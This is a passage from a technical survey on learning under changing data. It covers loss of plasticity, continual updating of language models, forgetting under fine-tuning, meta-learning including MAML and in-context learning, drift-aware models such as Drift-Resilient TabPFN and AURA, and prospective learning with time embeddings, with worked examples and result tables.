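A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on a sequence of two-class tasks, each a random pair from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which allow about half a million pairs. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 small training images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder on average, and the score covered only the latest task, so neither difficulty nor forgetting could explain a decline. Accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was near or below that of a linear model at every step size tested.

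In a second test, a network learned 100 classes of photos, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot had to relearn how to walk each time the floor's friction changed, which happened every two million steps. The standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about three million steps.

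Inside these networks, many units (the simple elements that make up each layer) had become inactive or nearly duplicated each other, and the weights had often grown large. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets units that contribute little. It measures the usefulness of a unit with a running average of

$$|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and the $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A reset gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's current predictions hardly change. The new unit is then exempt from resets for a while, since it would otherwise be the least useful again. In the 100-class test, a layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

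Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a continual source of randomness. But in their own experiments, a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept accuracy rising for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, although resets worked better. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, which suggests that non-linear units contribute to the loss. All these networks were small by current standards. In a test with shuffled digits, larger networks lost less plasticity but still lost some.

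### Updating language models with dated web text

Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so developers want to continue training an existing one. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated this with 114 monthly collections of web text from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on each month in turn and compared them with seven models retrained from scratch at intervals of about two years. The table gives each method's perplexity relative to a model trained on all the months.

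| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| EWC | +5.7% | +1.1% | +16.4% |
| Half new text, half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Same, with a declining learning rate | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Equal shares for all months so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Retraining every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Replay with a declining learning rate did about as well as retraining when tested on earlier months and better when tested on current ones, with 2.6 times less computation. Giving every month an equal share of the training text worked less well, because by the end only 1/114 of the text was new.

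The best amount of replay also depended on the subject. On current documentation for PyTorch, a software library released in 2016, training on equal shares of text from all months gave perplexity 12.6% above the reference model's, while training on new text alone matched the reference. On questions and answers about mathematics, which change slowly, equal shares gave perplexity 2.5% below the reference, and new text alone gave 3% above. No method did well on later months, though training on new text alone did slightly better than the others.

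### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

Forgetting also occurs when developers tune a finished language model for a particular skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. The table gives the change in accuracy on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in points.

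| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
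| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning mainly because the model trains on its own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data and the team kept the correct ones. Answers generated only once, before training began, did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning often also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

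In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a more specific explanation. They found that forgetting was greater when tuning moved the model's probabilities on the new task further, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When several answers are correct, reinforcement learning tends to strengthen those the model already favours, while supervised training may push it towards others. To test this, they had a small network label digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

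A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in that small test and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues report that the relation did not always hold in their experiments, which covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL divergence grew during tuning on mathematics problems, though they fell less in larger models. This supports the relation, but harder tuning could have both increased the divergence and lowered the scores, so the result can't show that the divergence itself causes forgetting.

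### When retention gets in the way

Under the usual measures, any loss of an old skill counts as a failure, even if nobody will need that skill again. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a learner on its current task throughout training. It compares a joint learner, which trains on data from all tasks so far, with a fresh learner, which restarts from random parameters at each task and uses only that task's data. Both make the same number of updates with the same batch size.

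The joint learner usually starts each task with a lower error. But if the tasks conflict, its final rule is a compromise, and its error settles at a higher level. Let I be this permanent disadvantage, and let Δ be the total extra error that a learner accumulates before its error settles. If I is positive, the two learners break even when a task lasts

$$N^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fresh}}-\Delta_{\text{joint}}}{I}$$

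steps. For example, if the fresh learner accumulates 100 extra errors, the joint learner 20, and the joint learner's final error rate is 4 points higher, the break-even point is 80/0.04 = 2,000 steps. In longer tasks, retention reduces average accuracy.

The joint learner averaged 68.1% accuracy on photos of ten kinds of object taken from 2004 to 2014, compared with 46.5% for the fresh learner. When each task lasted four times as long, the joint learner's lead shrank from 21.6 points to about 10. On five unrelated image collections it did worse than the fresh learner, with 43.0% against 47.0%. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks it succeeded 27% of the time and the fresh learner 51%, though both figures had error margins of over 30 points.

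Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that joint training assumes future tasks will resemble the mix of past ones. They propose "predictive continual learning", in which the learner chooses its training data using an explicit model of future tasks. They test this only by training on a window of recent tasks. In a simulation where the best parameters drift at random, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, but only one task when each lasted 1,000 steps. If the parameters move steadily in one direction, the best window under their theory is the newest task alone. A forecast could do better because it can extend the trend, which no window of past data does.

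### Two stored skills and no sign of which applies

In the alternating-label problem, a network can easily store both skills as two heads on the feature sign(x), one with weight +1 and one with weight −1. It would score 100% with no forgetting in a task-incremental test, where the model is told which task it is doing.

Storing both rules is not enough if the model isn't told which task it faces. Joint training, usually treated as the upper bound for continual learning, has 50% error, like any fixed predictor. EWC does no better with a single head. With λ = 1 and squared error, the old task pulls the head towards +1 and the new one pulls it towards −1, so the head ends at 0 and makes no prediction. Using the input to choose a stored head, as L2P does to choose prompts, also fails because the inputs look the same in both tasks. As with fine-tuning, one label from each new block identifies the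 right head, which leaves an average error of 5%.

A learner that had also worked out the 20-step schedule could switch heads in time, but this ability could not improve its score on most benchmarks. Van de Ven and colleagues assign classes to tasks at random in each run, and Dohare and colleagues pair them at random, so past tasks contain no information about which comes next. In the standard settings, the learner is also told during training when one task ends and the next begins, as *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* points out, so it doesn't have to detect the change. TiC-LM keeps its data in date order and scores models on later months, but the models aren't given the dates. Li and colleagues suggest adding them to the training documents in future work.

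## Meta-learning: learning how to adapt from few examples

Meta-learning is meant to speed up learning itself, so that a model can adapt to a new task from a handful of labels. At the lower level, the model adapts to one task using a few examples. An upper-level algorithm repeats this for many training tasks and adjusts whatever controls the adaptation, such as the model's starting parameters. If each hospital is a task, the lower level tunes a model to one hospital's scans, and the upper level searches for starting parameters that are easy to tune to any hospital.

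### MAML's inner and outer updates

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It looks for starting parameters θ from which one or a few gradient steps are enough. For each training task i, the inner update takes a step on a few labelled examples:

$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

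The outer update measures the loss of the adapted parameters on other examples from the same task, and changes the starting point to reduce the total over all sampled tasks:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

Here α and β are step sizes. The outer gradient is with respect to the starting parameters, so it accounts for how changing them would change the result of the inner step. The algorithm then discards the adapted parameters and samples new tasks.

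Suppose a regression model predicts w·v·x, where v represents the features and w the head. The correct rule is y = 2x in half the tasks and y = −2x in the other half. Training starts at w = 0 and v = 0.5, with squared error as the loss and both step sizes set to 0.1. Every example has x = 1.

In the first task, the prediction is 0 and the loss is 4. The gradient is −2 for w and 0 for v, so the inner step raises w to 0.2 and leaves v at 0.5. The prediction becomes 0.1 and the loss falls to 3.61. In the second task, w falls to −0.2 and the loss again falls to 3.61.

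In the outer update, the two tasks' gradients for w cancel, so w stays at 0. The gradient for v is −1.52 in each task, because a larger v makes the inner step move the prediction further in the right direction. The update therefore raises v from 0.5 to about 0.80. With more rounds, v approaches 2.24, where a single example makes the model exactly right in either task. Ordinary training on the pooled tasks would change neither parameter from this start, because the gradients for w cancel and the gradient for v is zero.

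Finn and colleagues saw a similar contrast with sine waves of varying height and phase. A network trained with MAML could adapt to a new wave from five points, but one pretrained on all the waves together could not adapt from a few points, because different training waves had different outputs for the same input. They also tested MAML on classifying photos into five unfamiliar classes, with one labelled example of each, and report an accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20% for guessing.

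First-order MAML reduces computation by ignoring how the inner step depends on the starting point. In the example above, this halves the gradient for v but keeps its direction. On the photos, the method's accuracy was almost the same, at 48.1%, and the network computations ran about a third faster.

### Feature reuse

In the regression example, adaptation changed only the head, and both tasks used the same v. This is feature reuse, and it could explain much of MAML's success. Finn and colleagues suggested that if the features suit many tasks, small changes, mainly in the top layer, may be enough for a new one. Their sine-wave results fit this idea. When all the labelled points lay in one half of the input range, the adapted network still reproduced the wave in the other half. The points alone do not determine the wave there, so the starting parameters must already have encoded something about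 sine waves in general. However, adaptation could change every layer, so the test does not isolate feature reuse.

If MAML works mainly by reusing features, it is closer to pretraining than its two-level optimization suggests, and it should struggle when a new task needs features that the training tasks did not.

### Tasks as independent draws

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out when experience with old tasks should help with new ones. The central assumption is that tasks are themselves independent draws from a fixed distribution Q. In the sampling scheme that Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, spells out, the learner receives n tasks drawn from Q and m examples drawn from each. It also has a family of hypothesis classes, such as one class for each possible set of features. It picks the class H with the lowest value of

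$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{h\in H}\hat L_i(h)$$

where $\hat L_i(h)$ is the training error of h on task i. Each task may use a different predictor h, but all of them must come from the same class.

Baxter's bound promises that, with enough tasks and enough examples of each, a class that contains good predictors for the training tasks will very probably contain good ones for new tasks from Q. For neural-network features, the number of tasks required grows in proportion to b, a measure of how complex the possible feature sets are. The number of examples required per task is of order

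$$a+\frac{b}{n}$$

where a is the number needed if the right features are already known. With a = 20 and b = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, a single task needs 1,020 examples, ten tasks need 120 each, and 1,000 tasks need only 21 each.

Meta-learning applies the iid assumption to tasks instead of examples, so the sample size that matters is the number of tasks. Suppose the family has 1,000 feature sets and the learner can measure exactly how well each one suits a task. With 100 tasks, the finite-class bound allows a gap of 23 percentage points between the average error on those tasks and the expected error on new ones. The same formula gave 2.3 points for 10,000 examples of a single task. Adding examples to the 100 tasks would not narrow the 23-point gap, because the learner already measures each task exactly.

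The order of the tasks also doesn't affect Baxter's average or MAML's sum, just as the order of the environments doesn't affect IRM or group DRO. If the tasks are successive years, next year's task is not a random draw from the same distribution as the past ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### New tasks unlike the training tasks

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, tested how meta-learning performs when new tasks differ from the training tasks. Each task was to tell whether five seconds of ground vibration contained an earthquake signal. They built 243 tasks by placing simulated signals in real noise and varying five settings of the simulator. They grouped the tasks by similarity and kept one group of 102 for testing. A second test used real earthquakes, which were less like the training data.

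Myren and colleagues compared two meta-learning methods that avoid second derivatives, first-order MAML and Reptile, with ordinary training followed by fine-tuning. Meta-learning adapted in fewer steps and overfitted less when labels were scarce or the network was small. With plenty of data and larger networks, the methods performed about equally well. On the real earthquakes, meta-learning almost always matched or beat ordinary training. But when there was a lot of training data per task, both did worse than a network trained from scratch on each test task. The researchers suggest that heavy training had made the models "dug-in", so that they needed more labels to adapt to very different data.

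The comparison of final accuracy uses each method's best result at any point during fine-tuning. In practice, a user would need extra labels to know when to stop, so these accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

### In-context learning

A network can also adapt without changing its weights, through in-context learning. A sequence model receives some labelled examples followed by a new case, all as part of its input, and its prediction for the new case depends on the examples. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, can continue the pattern by translating the fourth. The adaptation takes place in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing the input.

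To train such a model, one draws a task, generates a sequence of examples from it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error at every position. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, explain why this teaches the model to adapt. If task τ comes up with probability ψ(τ), the training sequences follow the mixture

$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,\tau(x_{1:n})$$

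where τ(x₁:ₙ) is the probability of the sequence under task τ. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best possible predictor is the one that predicts according to ξ, which means updating the probability of each task by Bayes' rule as the examples come in.

Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Before the first toss, the best forecast for heads is 50%. After one head, there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, so the forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A network trained on many such sequences minimises its loss by outputting these numbers, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. It needs some form of memory, because without the earlier tosses its best forecast would always be 50%.

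The range of training tasks determines what kind of adaptation the model learns. With only a few tasks, it can memorise them all and use the examples only to recognise which one it faces, which may not help with a new task. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, who made up to 2²⁴ tasks (about 17 million) from one set of handwritten digits by randomly transforming the images and reassigning the labels. In these experiments, models learned new tasks in context only if they were large enough and the set of training tasks was rich enough.

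More variety in the training tasks does not always improve accuracy. When Myren and colleagues sampled their training tasks more evenly across the different kinds, accuracy rose on the real earthquakes and fell on the simulated test tasks. In both cases, the sampling method that favoured tasks similar to the test tasks gave higher accuracy. They tested gradient-based methods rather than in-context learning, and did not vary the number of training tasks. Still, the result suggests that variety helps mainly by making it more likely that some training tasks resemble the new one.

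### Meta-training on sequences that change

The methods so far keep the task fixed within each training sequence. The important alternative is to train on whole histories in which the distribution changes. The histories are still independent draws, so the iid assumption now applies to histories instead of tasks. But each history keeps its order, and a model can learn from that order how the data change.

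Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Each sequence was divided into segments, and the probability of a 1 was fixed within each segment but drawn at random for each new one. The networks received no signal when a new segment began. When segment lengths were random, the better networks came very close to exact Bayesian algorithms designed for the same kind of switching. When all segments had the same length, the networks learned to predict the switches perfectly and matched a reference method that is given the switch times.

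In that test, a network could learn when to discard old evidence but not what would come next, because the new probability was random. In the alternating-label problem, the old task determines the new one, so a model could learn both.

Genewein and colleagues found that the networks' predictions were no longer guaranteed to be optimal on histories outside the family used in training. Performance also declined on sequences longer than 256 steps. One network had trained on sequences in which a switch was most likely at the midpoint, step 128. On a 512-step sequence with no switch, its accuracy fell most around steps 128 and 384, as if its predictions still gave some weight to a switch at those points.

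### Drift-Resilient TabPFN

Real histories are often too few for meta-training, so Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, generated about 30.7 million artificial data sets that change over time. They used these for a new version of TabPFN, an in-context learner for tables that reads an entire labelled data set as input and predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass.

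Each data set comes from a random causal model, in which each variable is computed from others using numerical weights. A second random model uses the date to change some of those weights. These changes can produce covariate, label or concept shift, depending on which variables serve as inputs and which as the label. The transformer learns to predict the labels of rows from later dates using earlier rows. In one demonstration with two-dimensional data, it was given data from four periods and moved its decision boundary correctly for the next three, though its confidence fell the further ahead it predicted.

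The table compares it with the best result of the other methods on data from later periods. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy.

| Measure | Synthetic data: best other | Synthetic data: Drift-Resilient | Real data: best other | Real data: Drift-Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUROC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
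| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gain in accuracy was 8.9 points on the eight synthetic data sets but only 2.4 on the ten real ones, where the AUROC hardly changed. Helli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to stronger shifts in the synthetic data and partly to real changes being more complex and harder to extrapolate. They acknowledge that their simulator may not capture some real shifts. The better calibration is still useful, because a wrong forecast does less harm when the model assigns it lower confidence.

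### AURA

Drift-Resilient TabPFN forecasts from a fixed set of past data. AURA, which Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, keeps receiving labels and combines them with a learned model of change. It summarises the adaptable parameters θ in a much shorter list of numbers z, the state. Meta-training on changing sequences learns a function G that turns z into θ, and a matrix F that describes how z tends to move. At each step, a Kalman filter first predicts the state and then corrects it using the new label:

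$$\hat z_{t|t-1}=F\hat z_{t-1},\qquad \hat z_t=\hat z_{t|t-1}+K_t\big(y_t-f_{G(\hat z_{t|t-1})}(x_t)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error. The gain $K_t$ sets the size of the correction, which is larger when the state is uncertain and smaller when labels are noisy.

With five labels per step, AURA had an error of 16.1% on photos with a gradually changing mixture of artificial damage, compared with 29.5% for online gradient descent and 41.8% for the unadapted network. The mixture followed a random walk, so its direction was unpredictable, and AURA's gain must have come mostly from faster correction rather than forecasting.

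A test on radio receivers gives better evidence that the learned model of change helps. AURA got 0.07% of bits wrong with six labelled signals in every frame, and 4.5% wrong with six in every fifth frame. With the same reduction in labels, the error of a Kalman filter that tracked all the parameters rose from 1.1% to 22%. Between labels, AURA relied on F alone while the radio channel kept changing. Without meta-training, the same short state gave error rates above 11%, so having fewer numbers to track was not enough.

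Gerson and colleagues also tested AURA on changes outside the family it was trained on. When they trained it on one radio simulator and ran it on another, it was only about as good as the best methods that track all the parameters. On kinds of image damage absent from training, its error was 10.0%, compared with 16.2% for online gradient descent and 9.9% for ROID, which needs no labels but works on whole batches.

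They trained it only on gradual change, then tested it on sudden switches between kinds of damage. The error was 46% just after a switch, 28% after ten updates and 19% after 40, with 15 labels per update. New labels can therefore correct a wrong forecast, although the test didn't compare it with other methods, which might have recovered faster.

### Shuffled tasks and ordered histories

Suppose first that MAML trains on separate blocks of the alternating-label problem, in random order. It learns the feature sign(x) and a head that one label can set to +1 or −1. If a signal marks the start of each block, the learner returns to its starting parameters, guesses the first label and is right for the rest of the block. It averages half a mistake per 20 steps, an error rate of 2.5%. It cannot use the fact that the tasks alternate, because either task was equally likely to come next in training.

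Without the signal, an in-context learner trained on single tasks can do much worse. If a tenth of its training labels were wrong, for example, it would learn to tolerate contradictions. Because it treats its whole input as one task, it would be wrong throughout the second block, like a model trained on pooled labels. It would then be right in almost all of the third block and wrong in the fourth, for an average error of about 50%.

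Suppose a sequence model trains on whole histories with blocks of 20 steps, and half the histories begin with task 1 and half with task 2. The ideal predictor guesses at the first step, and the first label determines the rest of the sequence. If block lengths in the training histories instead vary from 1 to 100, there are 200 possible schedules, as in the example for Hedge. If all schedules are equally common, the ideal predictor follows the majority of those that still fit the labels, so it again makes at most seven mistakes. Once it has identified the schedule, late labels no longer matter.

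A real network would only approximate this, and its design can prevent it from representing some patterns. AURA's main version multiplies each number in its state by a fixed factor at every step. Over 20 steps, each number is multiplied by the factor's 20th power, which is never negative. With a linear G, this version therefore cannot reverse the rule every 20 steps without new labels. A full matrix F could represent the cycle but takes much more computation.

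Using Hedge required someone to write down the 200 schedules, whereas the sequence model must be trained on many example histories, from similar systems or a simulator. If the true blocks last 150 steps, none of the 200 schedules fits the labels by step 101, and the network's training doesn't determine what it predicts after that. Adding histories with irregular switches would train it to follow recent labels when no schedule fits, as Hedge's reactive expert did.

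## Prospective learning: making time an input to the predictor

A sequence model can learn a schedule from thousands of example histories, but most organisations have only their own. Prospective learning is a framework for using that single history to learn how the best predictor changes, and then predicting at all later dates without further labels. De Silva and colleagues propose adding the date to the inputs and running ERM as usual.

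### A predictor for every future date

Prospective learning replaces the fixed distribution of the iid setting with a stochastic process, a sequence of random examples that can depend on one another and whose distributions can change. After t steps, the learner outputs a sequence of predictors h₁, h₂, …, one for each time step. This sequence is equivalent to a single function h(s, x) of the time step s and the input x. A time-agnostic predictor is the special case in which h does not depend on s.

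The prospective risk of h at step t is its expected average loss over the entire future, given the data so far:

$$R_t(h)=E\Big[\limsup_{\tau\to\infty}\frac1\tau\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+\tau}\ell(h_s(X_s),Y_s)\ \Big|\ Z_1,\dots,Z_t\Big]$$

Here Z_s is the pair (X_s, Y_s). The limsup is the highest level to which the average keeps returning, so it is defined even if the average never settles. The prospective Bayes risk is the lowest risk achievable with the same past data and full knowledge of the process's probabilities.

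The learner commits to its predictors at step t and receives no labels afterwards, so this is a harder test than online learning. In the alternating-label problem, a learner that correctly identifies the current task but ignores the date has a prospective risk of 50%, because its rule will be wrong in half of all future blocks.

An average over an infinite future is also unaffected by the losses in any finite period, so a predictor that is wrong for the next million steps and right afterward has a prospective risk of 0. For users who care more about the near future, De Silva and colleagues define a discounted version, in which the loss k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, about 65% of the weight falls on the next ten steps.

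### Four kinds of process

De Silva and colleagues illustrate the framework with sequences of 0s and 1s that have no informative input. If the data are iid and each label is 1 with probability 20%, the best predictor always predicts 0 and has a risk of 20%, which knowing the time cannot reduce.

If the labels are independent but the probability of a 1 alternates between 20% and 80%, a fixed predictor has a risk of 50%, while one that alternates with the date reaches 20%. Learners that were not given the relationship between the two probabilities, or how often the distribution changed, also reached 20% but needed more data.

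When labels depend on earlier labels, the latest one carries information about the next. In the two-state chain described in the first section, the label keeps its value with probability 0.1 and flips with probability 0.9. Each step multiplies the forecast's distance from 50% by 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, so the best forecast k steps ahead is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8^k)/2. This approaches 50% for distant steps, so the undiscounted risk is 50% for every predictor. With γ = 0.9, the best discounted risk is

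$$0.1\sum_{k\ge1}0.9^{k-1}\,\frac{1-0.8^k}{2}=\frac12-\frac{0.1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.8}{1-0.9\times0.8}=0.5-\frac{0.08}{0.56}=0.357$$

A learner that estimated the flip probability from the data approached this value, while a fixed predictor stayed at chance.

The distant future of a process can be predictable even if the process has an invariant distribution, meaning a set of state probabilities that one more step leaves unchanged. If the label flipped with certainty at every step, 50% for each state would be invariant, but knowing one label would be enough to predict all later ones. De Silva and colleagues conclude that an invariant distribution makes such prediction impossible, but distant forecasts fail in their example because the influence of the current label fades.

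In the last scenario, the learner's prediction influences the next label. The probability that the label stays the same depends on whether the learner predicted 0 or 1. But De Silva and colleagues set this probability to 0.1 in both cases in their simulation, so the predictions had no effect and the best discounted risk was again 0.357.

### What time-agnostic ERM cannot learn

De Silva and colleagues prove that time-agnostic ERM does no better than chance on some processes, and that it beats chance on others but never approaches the Bayes risk. Their proof of the first claim uses two tasks with opposite labels, much like the alternating-label problem.

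For the second claim, the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, each equally common. The labels of −1 and 1 never change, but the label of 0 flips at every step. Without label noise, a predictor that uses the date can be perfect, while a fixed one is wrong about 0 half the time, for an error of at least 1/6. (De Silva and colleagues give 1/3, because they add the error rates of the two tasks instead of averaging them, but their conclusion still holds.)

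An earlier position paper by De Silva and colleagues has a less artificial example, in which the two classes are Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction. Their centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one task, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other. The best fixed rule uses only the first coordinate and misclassifies 15.9% of examples. Switching to the best rule for each task would reduce the error to 7.9%.

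### When ERM with the date approaches the Bayes risk

Time-aware ERM, which De Silva and colleagues call prospective ERM, chooses a dated sequence of predictors from a class $H_t$ by its average loss on the past:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in H_t}\ \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell(h_s(x_s),y_s)$$

(Their general theorem uses a stricter version, which minimises the highest of several running averages.) They prove that its risk approaches the prospective Bayes risk if the class grows until it contains predictors close to the best possible, and if past averages become accurate estimates of future averages for all predictors in the class at once.

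The second condition replaces the finite-class bound used for iid data, and the proof is similar. Some dated predictor in the class is nearly as good as the best possible. The one ERM chooses did at least as well on past data, and its future average loss must be close to its past average.

This condition rules out classes that are too rich. If the class contained every possible sequence of tasks, some members would fit the past perfectly and be wrong at every later step. De Silva and colleagues prove that it is enough for the class to be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One example is the set of all schedules with whole-number block lengths. The learner starts with a few members and slowly adds more as data accumulate.

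The theorem also assumes a finite family of possible processes. Suppose task 1 either lasts forever or is permanently replaced by task 2 after some step N. Before the change, the data look the same in both cases, and a predictor that is right about the long run in one case is wrong in the other. The learner can wait until every possible change point has passed if N has ten possible values, but no wait is long enough if N can be any whole number. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a way to predict a change that past data give no sign of.

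It also gives no general bound on how much data the learner needs. For periodic processes, however, De Silva and colleagues prove that the amount needed grows at most in proportion to the length of the cycle. The learner can treat each position in the cycle as a separate ERM problem. The alternating-label problem has 40 positions, so after 400 steps the learner has ten examples for each.

The theorem's extension to discounted losses assumes that a predictor's excess discounted risk is at most a constant times its excess undiscounted risk. The two-state chain, which was the reason for introducing discounting, violates this assumption because every predictor there has zero excess undiscounted risk, while a bad one has positive excess discounted risk.

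De Silva's thesis lists convergence rates and infinite families among the open problems. It also conjectures that processes with more predictive information, which is the mutual information between past and future, need fewer examples. The periodic case conflicts with this conjecture. A cycle with a random starting point has predictive information equal to the logarithm of its length, about 5.3 bits for 40 steps and 11 bits for 2,000. Yet the longer cycle generally takes more data to learn, because the learner has to see each part of it at least once.

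### Earlier theory of dependent data

The proofs build on *Learning Whenever Learning Is Possible* (2021), in which Steve Hanneke studies learning when inputs come from a general stochastic process that need not be stationary. De Silva and colleagues describe its three settings: an inductive learner must predict using only the data up to some date, a self-adaptive learner also uses later inputs without labels, and an online learner keeps receiving labels. Hanneke derives conditions on the input process under which consistent learning is possible in each setting. Prospective learning differs from Hanneke's framework mainly in allowing the correct rule itself to change.

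De Silva and colleagues also cite results from the 1970s and 1980s which imply that stationarity alone does not make a sequence learnable. No single method can learn from a finite past to predict every sequence with finitely many symbols and stable long-run frequencies. Learning therefore requires some restriction on the possible patterns.

### Sine waves as a clock

In practice, De Silva and colleagues train an ordinary neural network with a time embedding, a list of functions of the date, as an extra input. They use 25 sines and 25 cosines:

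$$\varphi(t)=\big(\sin(\pi t/i),\ \cos(\pi t/i)\big),\qquad i=1,\dots,25$$

The i-th pair repeats every 2i steps, so the embedding contains cycles of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. The 20th pair repeats every 40 steps, which is exactly the cycle of the alternating-label problem. The correct rule then becomes

$$y_t=\mathrm{sign}\big(x_t\,\sin(\pi(t-\tfrac12)/20)\big)$$

The shifted sine is a weighted sum of the 20th sine and cosine. It is positive for steps 1 to 20 and negative for steps 21 to 40. The network only has to find this wave among the 25 pairs and combine its sign with the sign of x.

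### Results on alternating labels and images

Besides the alternating-label problem, De Silva and colleagues built two harder problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos). They numbered each dataset's ten classes from 1 to 10 and made four tasks from classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10. Labels restart from 1 in each task, so class 6 has label 3 in the second task and label 1 in the third. Each task lasts ten steps before the next begins, which again makes a 40-step cycle.

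They trained networks on the first t steps of the sequence and tested them on the rest, with one example per step and five random repetitions. The table shows the results from De Silva's thesis and the calculated error of the best fixed predictor.

| Problem | Chance error | Best fixed predictor | Network with time embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating labels | 50% | 50% | 0% after about 400 steps |
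| MNIST | 74.2% | 35% | Under 10% after 2,000 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 35% | Under 20% after 15,000 steps |

The 74.2% is the average error of random guessing over tasks with five, four, four and three labels. A fixed predictor can do much better, because four of the ten classes occur in only one task and always have the same label. If the classes within each task are equally common, a predictor that recognised every image and chose the best fixed label for each class would err 35% of the time. This 35% error rate is a more useful baseline than chance, and the time-aware network had a clearly lower error rate on both image problems.

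The three baselines did much worse than the time-aware network. Follow-the-Leader trains on all past data together. Online gradient descent updates the network once per step, using the latest eight examples. Bayesian gradient descent is a continual learning method that does not require information about when the task changes.

De Silva and colleagues also tested less regular sequences, in which the active pair of tasks changes every ten steps and a Markov chain chooses between the two tasks in the pair. Time-aware ERM again approached the Bayes risk, though more slowly. The learner does not have to model the chain to minimize the undiscounted risk, although it does according to De Silva's thesis. Far in the future, the learner can tell from the date which pair is active, but the latest task gives almost no information about which of the pair's two tasks will come up.

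When a single chain governed the tasks throughout, adding the date did not help, even with discounted losses. A forecaster for that case needs the latest task as an input, because the date alone does not determine which of the two tasks came last.

### The advantages of the time-aware network

The online and continual baselines are designed to keep updating, but De Silva and colleagues freeze them at step t and apply the same predictor to all later dates. This follows from the definition of prospective risk, and it is a fair test for a system that will receive no more labels, but it gives little information about one that will keep receiving them. When labels arrive promptly, the simple learner that reverses its rule after one contradiction is wrong on 5% of steps in the alternating-label problem, so using the date would lower the error rate by five percentage points instead of 50.

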